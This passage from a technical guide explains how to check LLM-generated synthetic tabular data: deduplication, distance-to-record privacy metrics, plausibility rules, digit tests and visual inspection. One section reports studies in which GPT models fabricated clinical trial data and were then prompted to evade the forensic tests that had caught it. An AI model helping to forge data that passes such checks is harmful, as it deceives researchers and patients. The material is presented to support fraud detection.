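Comparing full sets of shingles is slow, so MinHash makes a short signature for each record. It applies a hash function to every shingle and keeps only the smallest result, then repeats this with other hash functions. The probability that two records have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matching values in their signatures estimates that similarity.

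A million records would still make 500 billion pairs of signatures. *SEDD* (2025) describes the standard solution, which divides each signature into bands and compares only records that match in every value of at least one band. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses shingles of five characters and 112 hash values in 14 bands of eight. With those settings, the probability that a pair is compared is

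$$P = 1 - (1 - J^8)^{14}$$

The method has a 92% chance of selecting a pair for checking if the pair's similarity is 0.8, but only a 21% chance if it is 0.6. It then checks each selected pair against a threshold of 0.8, groups the matches and keeps one record from each group. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group even when A and C are quite different, so the method can remove records that aren't duplicates.

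MinHash is less suitable for short rows of numbers. If each field and its value counts as one shingle, the patients in rows 1 and 4 of the earlier table share three of their five distinct shingles (sex, age and height match, but the weights differ). Their similarity is 0.6, so the search would probably miss them. Five-character shingles would raise this pair's score, but they would also make unrelated records look alike, because every record contains the same field names.

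*Embeddings* can help find texts that have the same meaning in different words. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SemHash, a tool that processed 1.8 million records in 83 seconds on an ordinary processor. SemHash can also search for near-duplicates shared between training and test data, which would inflate test scores. *CuratorKIT* saves its embeddings so it can recognise a record from an earlier run, which is useful when someone generates a batch over several days. Embeddings are a poor choice for numerical fields, since changing an age from 61 to 16 may hardly change the embedding.

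For tables, a *mixed-type distance* is usually better. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) adds up the differences between the numerical values, then adds 1 for each category that differs. The numbers need a common scale, or a column of incomes would outweigh a column of ages:

$$d(x, y) = \sum_{\text{numbers}} \frac{|x_j - y_j|}{s_j} + \sum_{\text{categories}} [x_j \neq y_j]$$

$s_j$ could be the standard deviation of the column, and the bracket is 1 if the categories differ and 0 if they match. If weights have a standard deviation of 12 kg, the patients in rows 1 and 4 are 0.08 apart, and a difference in sex counts as much as a 12 kg difference in weight. Whether that is reasonable depends on the data, so the choice of scale should be recorded with the result.

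It is hard to predict how many more duplicates a near-duplicate search will find than exact matching. In 13,197 prompts that people had written to chatbots, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found 5.81% duplicates by exact matching and 31.32% with MinHash. But in the clinical data, exact matching marked 57.8% of the model's text strings as unique and MinHash marked 56.3%, because the model had mostly repeated itself word for word. The second comparison may understate the difference, however, because Lazem and Teahan ran it on a 2% sample, which would have left out at least one member of most near-duplicate pairs.

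### Setting the threshold

No single distance marks a near-duplicate in every dataset. Two patients who differ by a kilogram may be a rare coincidence in a table with 50 columns, but quite normal in one with four. The real data can supply the threshold:

1. Take a random sample of real records, the same size as the synthetic batch.
2. Find the distance from each real record to its nearest neighbour in the sample.
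3. Choose a low percentile of those distances, such as the 5th, as the threshold.
4. Count how many synthetic records have a synthetic neighbour closer than that.

About 5% of the synthetic records should fall below the threshold. If 20% do, the batch has four times as many close pairs as real data. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) suggests that when records are closer together in the synthetic data than in the real data, this can be a sign of *model collapse*, in which a generator loses variety. The real and synthetic samples must be the same size because neighbours get closer as a dataset grows.

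The procedure fails if the real data have many exact duplicates. In the mammography dataset, for example, more than a quarter of the rows have an exact match, so the 5th percentile of the distances is zero. No distance can be below zero, so even a batch with the same record in every row would seem to have no near-duplicates. For such data, it is better to compare the share of exact duplicates.

Without reference data, a reviewer can sort pairs of synthetic records by distance and read them, closest first, until the two records in a pair look like different cases. The distance at that point is a usable threshold for removing records, but this method can't show whether the number of close pairs is normal.

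### Distance to real records

If the model had access to real rows, hashing both datasets in the same way finds exact copies of them. For closer inspection, the standard measure is the *distance to closest record* (DCR), the distance from a synthetic record $s$ to the nearest record in the real data $R$:

$$\text{DCR}(s) = \min_{r \in R} d(s, r)$$

A DCR of zero means an identical match. As with near-duplicates, a small distance has to be compared with a baseline, since real patients can also resemble one another. The usual baseline is a *holdout set* of real records that the generator was never given. If synthetic records are much closer to the training data than to the holdout set, the generator has probably copied details of individual records.

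*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) uses a ratio to measure whether synthetic data contains too many close matches to real records. It splits the real data in two, measures the distance from each record in one half to its nearest neighbour in the other, and sets the threshold at a low percentile of those distances. It then divides the number of synthetic records whose nearest-neighbour distance is below the threshold by the number of real records expected below it. With equal numbers of synthetic and real records, a ratio of 1 is normal and a ratio of 3 means three times as many close matches as expected.

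Studies use "distance to closest record" (DCR) for different calculations, so their figures are often not comparable. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists several, including the average distance, the number of records below a threshold, and comparisons with a holdout set.

The average distance to the closest record (DCR) can be high even when some synthetic records are near-copies of real ones. In *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026) compared synthetic tables from two small language models, each either prompted with up to 100 real rows or fine-tuned on part of the table. They divided the average DCR by the average distance between neighbouring real records. The ratio was above 1 for every prompted model, which suggests little copying, and below 1 for every fine-tuned one. But in three of the six combinations of model and dataset,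 prompts with 100 examples produced more near-copies than any fine-tuned version. In one of those cases the ratio was still 7.97, because most records were far from any real one and raised the average despite the few near-copies. The number of very close matches should therefore be reported alongside the average.

Their distance also used only the numerical columns, so two people with the same numbers but different occupations would count as a near-copy.

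### Why a large distance does not prove privacy

Many researchers and companies use distance to closest record (DCR) as evidence that synthetic data protect the people in the real data. *TabKDE* (2026), a method for generating tables, still does. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) argues that DCR is unsuitable for this purpose. It tests a common rule, under which a synthetic dataset passes if the 5th percentile of its distances to the training data is at least as large as that of a holdout set.

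The researchers compared this distance test with *membership inference attacks*, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker trains many generators, half with the record and half without, and learns how the two groups' output differs. The main experiment used three older kinds of generator on three datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed the distance test. Yet the attacks often succeeded, and for some records their AUC was above 0.8, where 0.5 is chance.

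These were unusual records, chosen because they were likely to be vulnerable. But when the researchers attacked all 1,000 training records in one of the combinations, the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. The DCR did not indicate which records were at risk.

In the clearest example, only one person in a US census dataset had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. Generators trained with that person's record produced the value in 92% of their synthetic datasets, and generators trained without it never did. Anyone who saw the value in the output would know that this person's record had been used. The distance test missed this because one field has little effect on a distance over 15 columns. The synthetic records that contained the value were not the closest ones to the real person.

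None of these generators was a language model, and the attacks require similar data and a lot of computing. Pelusi and colleagues tried two simpler attacks on their language models, and neither did much better than chance, even on the fine-tuned models whose records were closest to real ones. Those attacks were probably weaker, since one relied on the same kind of distance as DCR and the other on how well the model predicted each record. In both studies, distance was a poor measure of this risk, because such attacks can fail when the distance is small and can succeed when it is large.

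DCR is still useful for finding copied rows. The histograms in *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* have no spike at zero, even when the generator had only 30 real records to learn from. This is good evidence that the generator didn't copy whole rows, but it isn't enough to support the paper's broader claim that no individual records leaked. A search for synthetic values that belong to only one real person would have caught the "Holland-Netherlands" case, but it would miss a person who is identifiable only by a combination of common values.

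## Finding implausible values and invented patterns

A record can parse, have a label and be unique, yet describe a patient who could not exist. Such records are often called hallucinations, as are a language model's citations of court cases that never took place. A checker can reject one of those citations because the case isn't real. Synthetic patients aren't supposed to be real, so the checker has to test whether they could exist.

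### What counts as a hallucination in a table

Researchers use the word in different ways. *DISCO-TAB* (Ilaty, Shirazi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to medically implausible records, such as a male patient with a pregnancy diagnosis. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) uses it for rows with incorrect labels.

In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) distinguish factuality (agreement with the real world) from faithfulness (agreement with the source material). In their example, a model summarises part of a travel guide that doesn't mention Canada's capital. A summary that gives the capital as Ottawa is true but unfaithful, while one that gives it as Montreal is false and unfaithful. They also quote a medical definition of hallucination that includes any misleading information that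 could harm a patient's care.

A hallucination in a synthetic table could be defined as data that contradicts a known fact, departs from the reference distribution, or could mislead someone. In hard cases, the same data may count as a hallucination under one definition but not another.

| Case | Breaks a known fact? | Departs from the reference distribution? | Could mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 men among 200 breast cancer patients | No | No, about 1% of real cases are in men | Unlikely |
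| 60 men among 200 breast cancer patients | No | Yes | Yes, anyone studying who gets the disease |
| One woman with prostate cancer | Yes, if the field records sex at birth | Barely, since one record hardly changes any statistic | Yes, a student who reads that record |
| A transfusion for exactly every twentieth patient | No | Not if the real rate is 5% and nobody checks the order | Yes, a program that uses the order of the rows |

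The first definition allows for a rare but possible patient, but applying it requires a list of facts. The second can't be used to judge a single record in isolation. The third depends on who uses the data and for what, so a script can't count the cases that meet it.

Pilgram and colleagues chose a stricter definition for their own experiment. They counted a synthetic record as a hallucination if no record in the real population matched it exactly:

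$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{|S \setminus P|}{|S|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of synthetic records, and $S \setminus P$ is the set of records in $S$ that do not occur in the population $P$. The study treated 12 large health datasets as complete populations, made 6,354 versions of them with different columns, and trained seven generators, none of them language models, on 10,000 records from each version. The median hallucination rate was 99.1%, and it rose with the number of columns and the number of possible values.

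This definition is too strict for checking a batch. A real patient's record from a year later would probably count as a hallucination, because few patients match another in every column of a wide table. A generator that returned its training data unchanged would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a very low rate may indicate copying.

The hallucination rate was also of little use for predicting how useful the data were. For most generators it had no detectable effect on prediction models trained on the synthetic records, and the largest effect was a fall in AUC of 0.0002 per percentage point. Models trained on synthetic data could still perform worse than those trained on real data. With Californian hospital records, the median AUC of one type of model was 0.810 after training on real data and 0.666 after training on synthetic data.

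Searching for implausible values and hallucinated patterns separately is more practical, because a rule can find an implausible value in a single record, while finding a hallucinated pattern requires searching the whole batch.

### Five kinds of rule

The rules below go from simple to complex. A script should run them in this order because the later ones need values that have passed the earlier ones.

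| Check | Example of a rule | Record that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Age is from 18 to 89 | The patient is 210 |
| Format | The operation date is a real date | 2025-02-30 |
| Arithmetic | BMI equals weight divided by height squared | 160 cm, 64 kg and a BMI of 31.0 |
| Date order | Discharge does not come before the operation | Operation on 4 May, discharge on 3 May |
| Functional dependency | Coordinates determine the state | Denver's coordinates with "Florida" |

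It helps to give a range check two pairs of limits, one for impossible values and one for unlikely values. A script can reject a height of 1.6 in a column of centimetres, but a person should look at a height of 215. Rejecting every unlikely value would remove the rare patients who make a dataset realistic.

*Format.* A format check should test whether dates exist, because 2025-02-30 fits the usual pattern of digits and hyphens but isn't a real date. Some numbers, such as payment card numbers, also contain a check digit calculated from the other digits. If a model picks the last digit at random, about one card number in ten will pass this check.

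*Arithmetic.* Totals should equal the sum of their parts, allowing for rounding. A patient who is 160 cm tall and weighs 64 kg has a BMI of 25.0. But if a hospital calculated the BMI before rounding the height and weight to whole numbers, the recorded figure could be from 24.7 to 25.4. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* lists the GRIM test among forensic methods. For records that summarise groups, the test checks whether a mean is possible for the sample size. If 28 patients each have a whole-number score, their mean can be 3.46 or 3.50, but not 3.48.

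The script can check that the events are in the right order and that the patient's age matches the date of birth and the date of the visit.

*Functional dependencies* include rules that limit a value without fixing it. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a shop that can deliver a paid order for a digital product by email, download or app, but not by post.

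### Finding the rules in real data

An expert can write the rules, but some can also come from the reference data. For each sex, *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* (2022) took the three most common diagnoses that occurred only in that sex in the real records, then measured how often they appeared in the other sex in the synthetic records.

Zhao, Guan and Liu gave a language model 100 real rows and a summary of each column, and had it propose rules. Ordinary code then tested each rule on the whole real table and kept it if at most 0.5% of the relevant rows broke it. When a rule failed, the model received up to 20 rows that broke it and could revise it up to three times. The final rules detected violations better than rules from a single prompt in all 18 comparisons.

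A threshold like this can turn a strong tendency into a rule. If 0.4% of the breast cancer patients in a real table are men, the rule "breast cancer patients are female" would still pass the threshold. The researchers' repair program, which replaces values that break a rule, would then change the sex of every male breast cancer patient in the synthetic data to female. An expert should review any rule that has exceptions in the real data.

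After repair, no synthetic record broke any of the retained rules that applied to it. This is weak evidence of quality, because the program repaired the records with the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. The repairs also did little damage elsewhere, which is a better sign. Prediction models trained on the repaired data improved on four of seven datasets, and their average score fell by at most 0.042 on the other three.

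### Why the order of the columns matters

Xu and colleagues at Virginia Tech found misplaced US coordinates when they tested GReaT, and they attribute the errors largely to the random order of the columns in training.

In principle, the order shouldn't matter. The probability of a row can be split up in any order, for example:

$$p(\text{state}, \text{lat}, \text{lon}) = p(\text{state})\; p(\text{lat} \mid \text{state})\; p(\text{lon} \mid \text{state}, \text{lat})$$

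$$p(\text{state}, \text{lat}, \text{lon}) = p(\text{lat})\; p(\text{lon} \mid \text{lat})\; p(\text{state} \mid \text{lat}, \text{lon})$$

One column order can be much easier to learn than another. If the state comes before the latitude and longitude, the model only has to generate coordinates that occur in that state. If the coordinates come first, it has to infer from the digits of two numbers which side of a border the point is on. A model trained on shuffled columns has to learn all six possible orders of these three fields. For 15 columns, there are about 1.3 trillion orders.

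The researchers' method, *PAFT*, finds the functional dependencies in the real table and uses them to choose a fixed column order. A field that determines another comes first, so the state comes before the state bird. But when several fields jointly determine another, the field they determine comes first. Latitude and longitude determine the state, so the model writes the state and then a point inside it. PAFT orders all the columns to satisfy as many of these preferences as possible, then fine-tunes the model on rows in that order.

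The table compares the two methods on the same small model, a reduced version of GPT-2.

| Rule | Broken with random order (GReaT) | Broken with chosen order (PAFT) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates match the state | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| Colorado only | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| West Virginia only | 22.3% | 3.4% |
| Coordinates in a table of Californian homes are in California | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Education level matches its numerical code | 1.2% | 0.5% |

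Colorado is almost a rectangle, so nearly any latitude and longitude within its ranges give a point inside the state. West Virginia has an irregular border, so the model has to match the two numbers more closely. An average over all states would hide this difference, so it helps to count violations separately for each category.

On the Californian homes, a fixed order reduced the similarity of individual columns to the real ones from 0.89 to 0.83. Xu and colleagues argue that larger models would still need the method, but they base this mainly on the cost of fine-tuning such models and did not test it. For someone who prompts a large model, putting the state before the coordinates takes no extra work and may help.

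The rule check also found errors that a more general test missed. A random forest trained to tell real locations from GReaT's was right 50.47% of the time, close to chance.

### Plausible values that still fail

Values can fit the schema and still be unusable. In *SynSQL*, Habibollah and Rafiei (2026) had language models fill small databases for testing programs that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Each question came with a correct query, so the invented database should have contained data that matched it.

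About 99% of the databases followed their schemas, including the links between tables. But the correct query returned nothing for 84 of 500 sampled questions. In 40 cases, the system had left out a table or column that the query needed. In the other 44, the values did not match the query's conditions, although the researchers attribute 17 of these to ambiguous or inconsistent test questions. One database contained "owner" where the query required "OWNER". Another had districts called "Prague 1" and "Prague 2" where the query required "Prague".

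"Prague 1" is a real district, so no general rule would flag it, but it does not match the conventions of this database. Checking against a list of the values in the real column would catch the error, as would running a few typical queries on the synthetic data.

Empty results can also make a tested program look better than it is, because a wrong query that returns nothing matches a correct one that returns nothing. This may partly explain why one program scored 80.5% on databases that GPT-4.1-mini had written in a single pass, but only 66.75% on the original ones. Nearly a third of the correct queries returned nothing on the single-pass databases.

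Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Team, Then Trim*, measured how much rule checks add to a longer quality-control process. They divided the columns among several language models, which wrote them in sequence, and then put each batch through three stages:

1. A sanity check removes rows with impossible values, categories or combinations.
2. A prediction model scores how surprising each row's label is. The process keeps a middle range of scores, then accepts the batch only if it adds more information than a resampled batch of real rows.
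3. A diversity check groups the real rows into clusters and accepts the batch only if it spreads the data more evenly over them.

In a simulated diabetes dataset with only ten original rows, the full process raised the AUC for identifying high-risk patients from 64.2% to 77.0%. Most of the gain from quality control came from the stages after the sanity check, which contributed little because the models rarely generated values that broke the rules for such familiar columns.

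This is a reason to use more than rules, but the later stages also have problems. The second stage can discard a rare but possible patient because the prediction model gives that patient's label a low probability. It also selects from a mixture of synthetic and resampled real rows, so the accepted data can contain copies of real records. If the researchers included those copies when they measured realism, the synthetic data would have seemed more realistic than it was.

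### Patterns that no single record shows

In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (2025), 64.7% of the patients from GPT-3.5 with a recognisable gender were male, as were 92.8% of those from a GPT-4 model, compared with 49% in the UK census. A teacher reading a single case could not detect this imbalance.

Models can follow a strict rule and still get the proportions wrong. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on health records for 20 diseases. Five of them produced significantly wrong sex ratios for 17 or 18 diseases. The ratios for prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, were correct, probably because each occurs in only one sex. The two smallest models seemed less biased, mainly because many of their records were invalid, which left fewer to test.

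### The fabricated eye-surgery trial

The best-known forensic examination of such data looked at results from a fake clinical trial. In November 2023, Italian eye surgeons showed in *JAMA Ophthalmology* how easily someone could fake a trial. They used GPT-4, with a feature that lets it write and run code, to produce results for 160 male and 140 female invented patients with keratoconus, a disease that deforms the cornea. In the fake data, one type of corneal transplant had better results than another, but a real trial with 77 patients had found similar results for both.

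The journal *Nature* asked two biostatisticians, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to examine the data. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), they found three main problems:

- Many patients' names did not fit their recorded sex.
- Too many ages ended in 7 or 8.
- Eye measurements before surgery had no correlation with those after it.

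Code that filled each column separately would produce the first and third. This is an inference from the results, since the reports do not describe the code.

In a second examination, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, Wjst (2023) obtained the data from the surgeons and confirmed the mismatched names. Wjst also found that the table had no missing values, that operations were dated to weekends, and that a measure of visual acuity took only five different values. An unusual number of patients were exactly 17. A script could have changed every age below 17 to 17, which would also explain some of the extra ages ending in 7.

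Some of these signs are stronger than others. Planned surgery seldom takes place at weekends, whereas 29% of random dates would fall on a Saturday or Sunday, so frequent weekend dates are suspicious. A lack of missing values is weaker evidence, because researchers sometimes share only complete records. Wjst also disputed one of the original findings, writing that a high correlation between visual acuity before and after this operation should not be expected. Judging whether a missing relationship is a fault therefore requires knowledge of the subject or real data from similar patients.

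### Digit tests

Checking for the excess of ages ending in 7 or 8 is an example of a *terminal-digit test*. If values cover a wide range and people record them precisely, each last digit should occur about 10% of the time. Among 300 patients, about 60 should have an age ending in 7 or 8, with a standard deviation of 7. More than 80 would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

That figure applies only if someone chose 7 and 8 before looking at the data. There are 45 pairs of digits, so the chance that at least one pair will stand out is much higher. The chi-square test described for hash digits avoids this problem if it covers all ten last digits and expects each to appear in a tenth of the values. If the digits are evenly distributed, the chi-square statistic exceeds 21.7 about 1% of the time.

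Real data often fail this test for good reasons. Nurses round blood pressures to the nearest 10, and patients round their weight. A limited range also makes some final digits more common than others. Between 18 and 89, eight ages end in 8 and eight end in 9, but only seven end in each of the other digits. This makes almost no difference in a table of 300 patients, but in one as large as Barr and colleagues' (6,166 patients), perfectly random ages would usually fail the test.

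The last digits of the real column are therefore a better standard than an even distribution. If real weights often end in 0 or 5 and synthetic ones do not, the synthetic digits are too evenly distributed. They can also be too uneven, since chat models tend to avoid multiples of 10 when asked for random numbers.

*Benford's law* concerns the first digit instead. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, such as city populations or invoice amounts, the share of numbers that start with digit $d$ is about

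$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

About 30.1% start with 1, and only 4.6% start with 9. Made-up numbers often have a more even spread.

Benford's law does not apply to numbers within a narrow range. For example, nearly all adult heights in centimetres start with 1, and most adult ages start with 2 to 7. The law also fails for assigned numbers, such as postcodes, and for prices set just below a round number. In a malware table, it might suit counts of system calls, which can range from one to many thousands, but not a column of yes/no permissions.

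Wjst recognised that the law did not suit the eye measurements and instead tested whether their second and third digits were evenly distributed. They were not, but this is weak evidence of fabrication, because these digits can also be uneven in real data that falls within a narrow range. For example, the second digit of an adult's height in centimetres is usually 5, 6, 7 or 8.

A program can learn the normal digit frequencies from real data instead of assuming they follow a fixed law. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* (2021) used this approach on genetic measurements from 100 real tumour samples and 50 fabricated ones, and separated them almost perfectly. The fabricated samples came from simple methods, such as random numbers and resampling, so a language model's output might be harder or easier to detect.

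### When the prompt describes the tests

Soon after the 2023 demonstration, Wilkinson examined other datasets made with GPT. He told Hanson, in *AI’s data fakery is ‘scary’, but the problem is already huge*, that all would fail "even modest scrutiny". Andrea Taloni, one of the Italian surgeons, warned that a forger could fix such faults with further prompts.

Taloni, Coco, Wjst and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*. In November 2024, they had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. The datasets failed 103 of 304 forensic tests (33.9%). Names that did not fit the patient's gender, baseline visits at weekends and very weak correlations between variables each occurred 12 times, so probably in every dataset. Wrongly calculated ages occurred nine times and repetitive last digits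 seven times.

The researchers then built a customised version of ChatGPT with detailed instructions for avoiding these faults. Its 12 datasets failed only 14 of the 304 tests (4.6%), and four datasets passed as authentic. The other eight still had faults such as suspiciously shaped distributions.

The researchers wrote the instructions after seeing the results of the first examination, so the improvement shows that a model can avoid failing tests it has been told about. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may need less help, but GPT-5.2's poor results in Zhao, Du and Wang's audit showed that they do not avoid every fault on their own.

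People who generate data for honest purposes face a milder version of the same problem. If a prompt tells the model to avoid weekend visits and uneven last digits, the data will pass those two checks but may not be more realistic in other ways. It therefore makes sense to leave some checks out of the prompt and use them only on the finished batch.

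## Reading and plotting a sample of the records

Scripts find only the faults someone thought to look for. A person who reads some of the records and plots the columns may notice others. A random sample is enough for reading, but the plots should use the whole batch.

### How many records to read

A program should choose the rows to read, for example by shuffling the row numbers and taking the first 100. Reading the first 100 rows of the file is risky because the start of a batch can differ from the rest. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, every batch of normally distributed numbers requested from a model began with values from a very narrow range. The reader should decide what counts as a fault before starting and record a verdict on each row.

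If a share $p$ of the batch is faulty, the probability that $n$ random records are all sound is $(1-p)^n$. When a reader finds no faults, the 95% upper limit for $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in this "rule of three" is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that an exact formula is more flexible when other confidence levels are needed. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

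| | 100 records read | 300 records read |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit if none is faulty, 95% confidence | 2.95% | 0.99% |
| Upper limit if none is faulty, 99% confidence | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance of missing a fault in 1% of records | 37% | 5% |
| Chance of missing a fault in 0.1% of records | 90% | 74% |

A clean sample of 100 is therefore compatible with almost 300 faulty records in a batch of 10,000. If one of the 100 is faulty, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7%.

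These figures assume that the reader notices every fault in the sample. If the reader notices only half, the limit doubles, to about 6% for 100 records. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no harms. Planting a few errors in the sample gives a rough idea of what share of faults the reader notices.

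Reading records also reveals little about their distribution. In *UnpredictaBench* (2026), models' numbers often looked right when a test covered 100 values but did worse when it covered all 500 or 1,000. Larger samples make any test stricter, so the plots should include every record.

### What each plot can reveal

| Plot | Fault it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram or bar chart | Spikes at favourite values | Wide bins hide spikes and gaps |
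| Cumulative curve or quantile plot | Too few extreme values | The ends depend on a few records |
| Value against generation order | Drift or cycles within a batch | Sorting the file destroys the order |
| Missing-value map | Fields that go missing together | Isolated gaps are too small to see |
| Scatter plot | A lost relation between two columns | Dots cover one another |
| Correlation heatmap | Lost relations among many columns | The colour scale exaggerates or hides differences |
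| PCA projection | Clumps and gaps | It leaves out most dimensions |

### One column at a time

A histogram groups values into bins and draws a bar for each. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients are aged 42, and the others are spread evenly from 18 to 89. Sturges' rule, a common default, would use 11 bins of about six and a half years each. The bar containing 42 would be about 50% taller than the others, which could look like a real excess of patients in their forties. With one bar per year of age, the bar at 42 would be more than four times as tall as its neighbours. The wide bins also make the other bars uneven, because some bins contain six whole-number ages and others seven.

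In *Looks Good To Me*, Correll, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how often people miss such faults. They showed 32 people sets of 20 small charts. In each set, 19 charts plotted random draws from a normal distribution, and one had a spike, a gap or a clump of outliers affecting 10 to 20 of its 50 points. Participants knew which kind of flaw to look for, but picked the right chart only 48.6% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. In histograms with seven bars, the number Sturges' rule recommends for 50 points, they found gaps 7% of the time. With 14 bars, they found them 36% of the time.

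Density plots, which show a smooth curve instead of bars, did best overall (56.8%, against 40.9% for histograms). But when a fifth of the points had the same value, 35% of answers were correct with a heavily smoothed curve and 85% with a row of faint dots. Smoothing can also fill in a real gap, as a violin plot (a mirrored density curve) does in an example from *Analyzing the Fine Structure of Distributions* (2019).

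*Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) suggests drawing a density curve over a histogram to check that the two agree. This helps, but the usual default settings for both assume a bell-shaped distribution, so both can hide the same spike. A much narrower setting is a better check. Narrow bins also reveal real habits. In *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (2009), Buja, Cook and colleagues plotted tips from 244 restaurant parties in ten-cent bins and found peaks at whole and half dollars. A synthetic column of tips without those peaks would be too smooth.

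A cumulative curve needs no bins, and a value the model repeats often appears as a vertical step. Missing extremes are harder to see because the curve is nearly flat at both ends. A *quantile plot* shows them better. It plots the 1st percentile of the synthetic column against the 1st percentile of the real one, then the 2nd against the 2nd, and so on. If the distributions match, the points lie on the diagonal.

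In the coat-prompt experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the heights GPT-4o generated had a standard deviation of 3 cm instead of the requested 10. If both distributions were normal, the 5th percentile would be 168 cm instead of 153, and the 95th would be 178 cm instead of 185. Plotting the generated quantiles against the requested ones would give a line with a slope of 0.3 instead of 1. The last few points at each end of such a plot vary a lot by chance, so a bend there is weaker evidence of a mismatch than a wrong slope along the whole line.

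Drawing these plots with a tested script is safer than asking a chat model for them. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) asked a model 100 times to plot the same course-evaluation scores. Some of the histograms had odd gaps, and none matched the scale of the reference plot, because the model had trimmed the values.

### Generation order and missing values

To check for drift, the reviewer needs each record's request number and its position in the response. Plotting a column against position can reveal values that slowly rise, a range that narrows, or a cycle. With thousands of records, a line through the median of every 50 values makes slow drift easier to see. If the batch came from several responses, each should have its own line, or drift that restarts with every response may look like noise.

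Cycles are easier to find with the *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely values $k$ places apart resemble each other:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-k}(x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t+k}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}$$

For 1,000 values in random order, about 95% of these figures fall between -0.06 and 0.06. A sequence that repeats every ten values has an $r_{10}$ close to 1. Plotting each value against the previous one can reveal other patterns. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only its last digit, it tended to jump between 7 and the digits 1 and 2, according to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*.

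A missing-value map is a grid with a row for each record and a column for each field, with missing cells coloured in. Responses that were cut off show up as gaps in the last few fields, and a solid block that starts at row 800 suggests that the model stopped filling in a field. The map should use the raw output, with a different colour for each kind of gap. If 10,000 records are plotted on a screen 1,000 pixels high, each row of pixels covers ten records, so isolated gaps can vanish, but a count of missing values for each field will still include them.

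### Several columns at once

A scatter plot of height against weight should show a cloud of points that slopes upward. In a plot of the first table by Barr and colleagues, the points would probably fill a rectangle.

Overlapping dots can hide both the shape of the cloud and any duplicates, because 300 identical records look like one dot. Making the dots partly transparent helps. If each dot has opacity $a$, then $k$ dots in the same place have a combined opacity of $1-(1-a)^k$. With $a = 0.1$, one dot is 10% opaque and ten are 65%, but 44 are 99%, so further copies make no visible difference. Moving each dot slightly at random is another common remedy, but it is a poor choice here because it makes exact duplicates look like different patients.

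A correlation heatmap shows the correlation between each pair of columns as a coloured square, so it can cover a table too wide for separate scatter plots. Some software stretches the colour scale to fit the data, which can make a correlation of 0.1 look as strong as one of 0.9. Setting the scale from -1 to 1 for both real and synthetic data prevents this. Columns with a correlation near zero can still have a curved relationship, so important pairs also need a scatter plot.

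The columns need a common scale before a PCA projection. Otherwise, recording height in millimetres instead of centimetres would multiply its variance by 100, and height might dominate the plot. The axes should come from the real data, with the synthetic records projected onto them. Clumps suggest the model repeatedly generates a few types of patient, and gaps suggest types it never generates. A similar projection of text embeddings can help with free-text fields, where badly formatted text may appear as outliers.

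Overlap in the projection is weak evidence that the datasets match. PCA keeps the directions in which records vary most, but a strict relation between columns leaves very little variation in some other direction, which PCA discards. Suppose two columns, each scaled to a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.95 in the real data and 0 in the synthetic data:

| Direction | Real variance | Synthetic variance |
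|---|---|---|
| Both columns rise together | 1.95 | 1 |
| One rises as the other falls | 0.05 | 1 |

The synthetic records would mostly lie inside the cloud of real records along the first direction, but would have 20 times the real variance along the second. A plot of only the first direction would not show this excess variance. Plotting the last components as well as the first two can reveal broken relations like this.

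### Avoiding wishful seeing

People easily see patterns in random noise. Wickham, Cook and colleagues call this apophenia in *Graphical inference for infovis*. Someone who hopes to use a batch may make the opposite mistake and overlook a real difference. The visual inspection in the Brighton preprint offered little protection against this mistake because the inspector was one of the preprint's authors.

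The plots of both datasets should use the same axis limits, bins and number of records. Plotting software normally fits each plot's axes to its data, so two sets of heights with standard deviations of 3 cm and 10 cm can look equally spread out.

Comparing two real samples shows how much difference to expect by chance. The reviewer splits the real data at random into two halves, plots one against the other, then plots a synthetic sample of the same size against the first half. If the two real halves differ as much as the synthetic and real samples do, the plot gives no reason to reject the batch.

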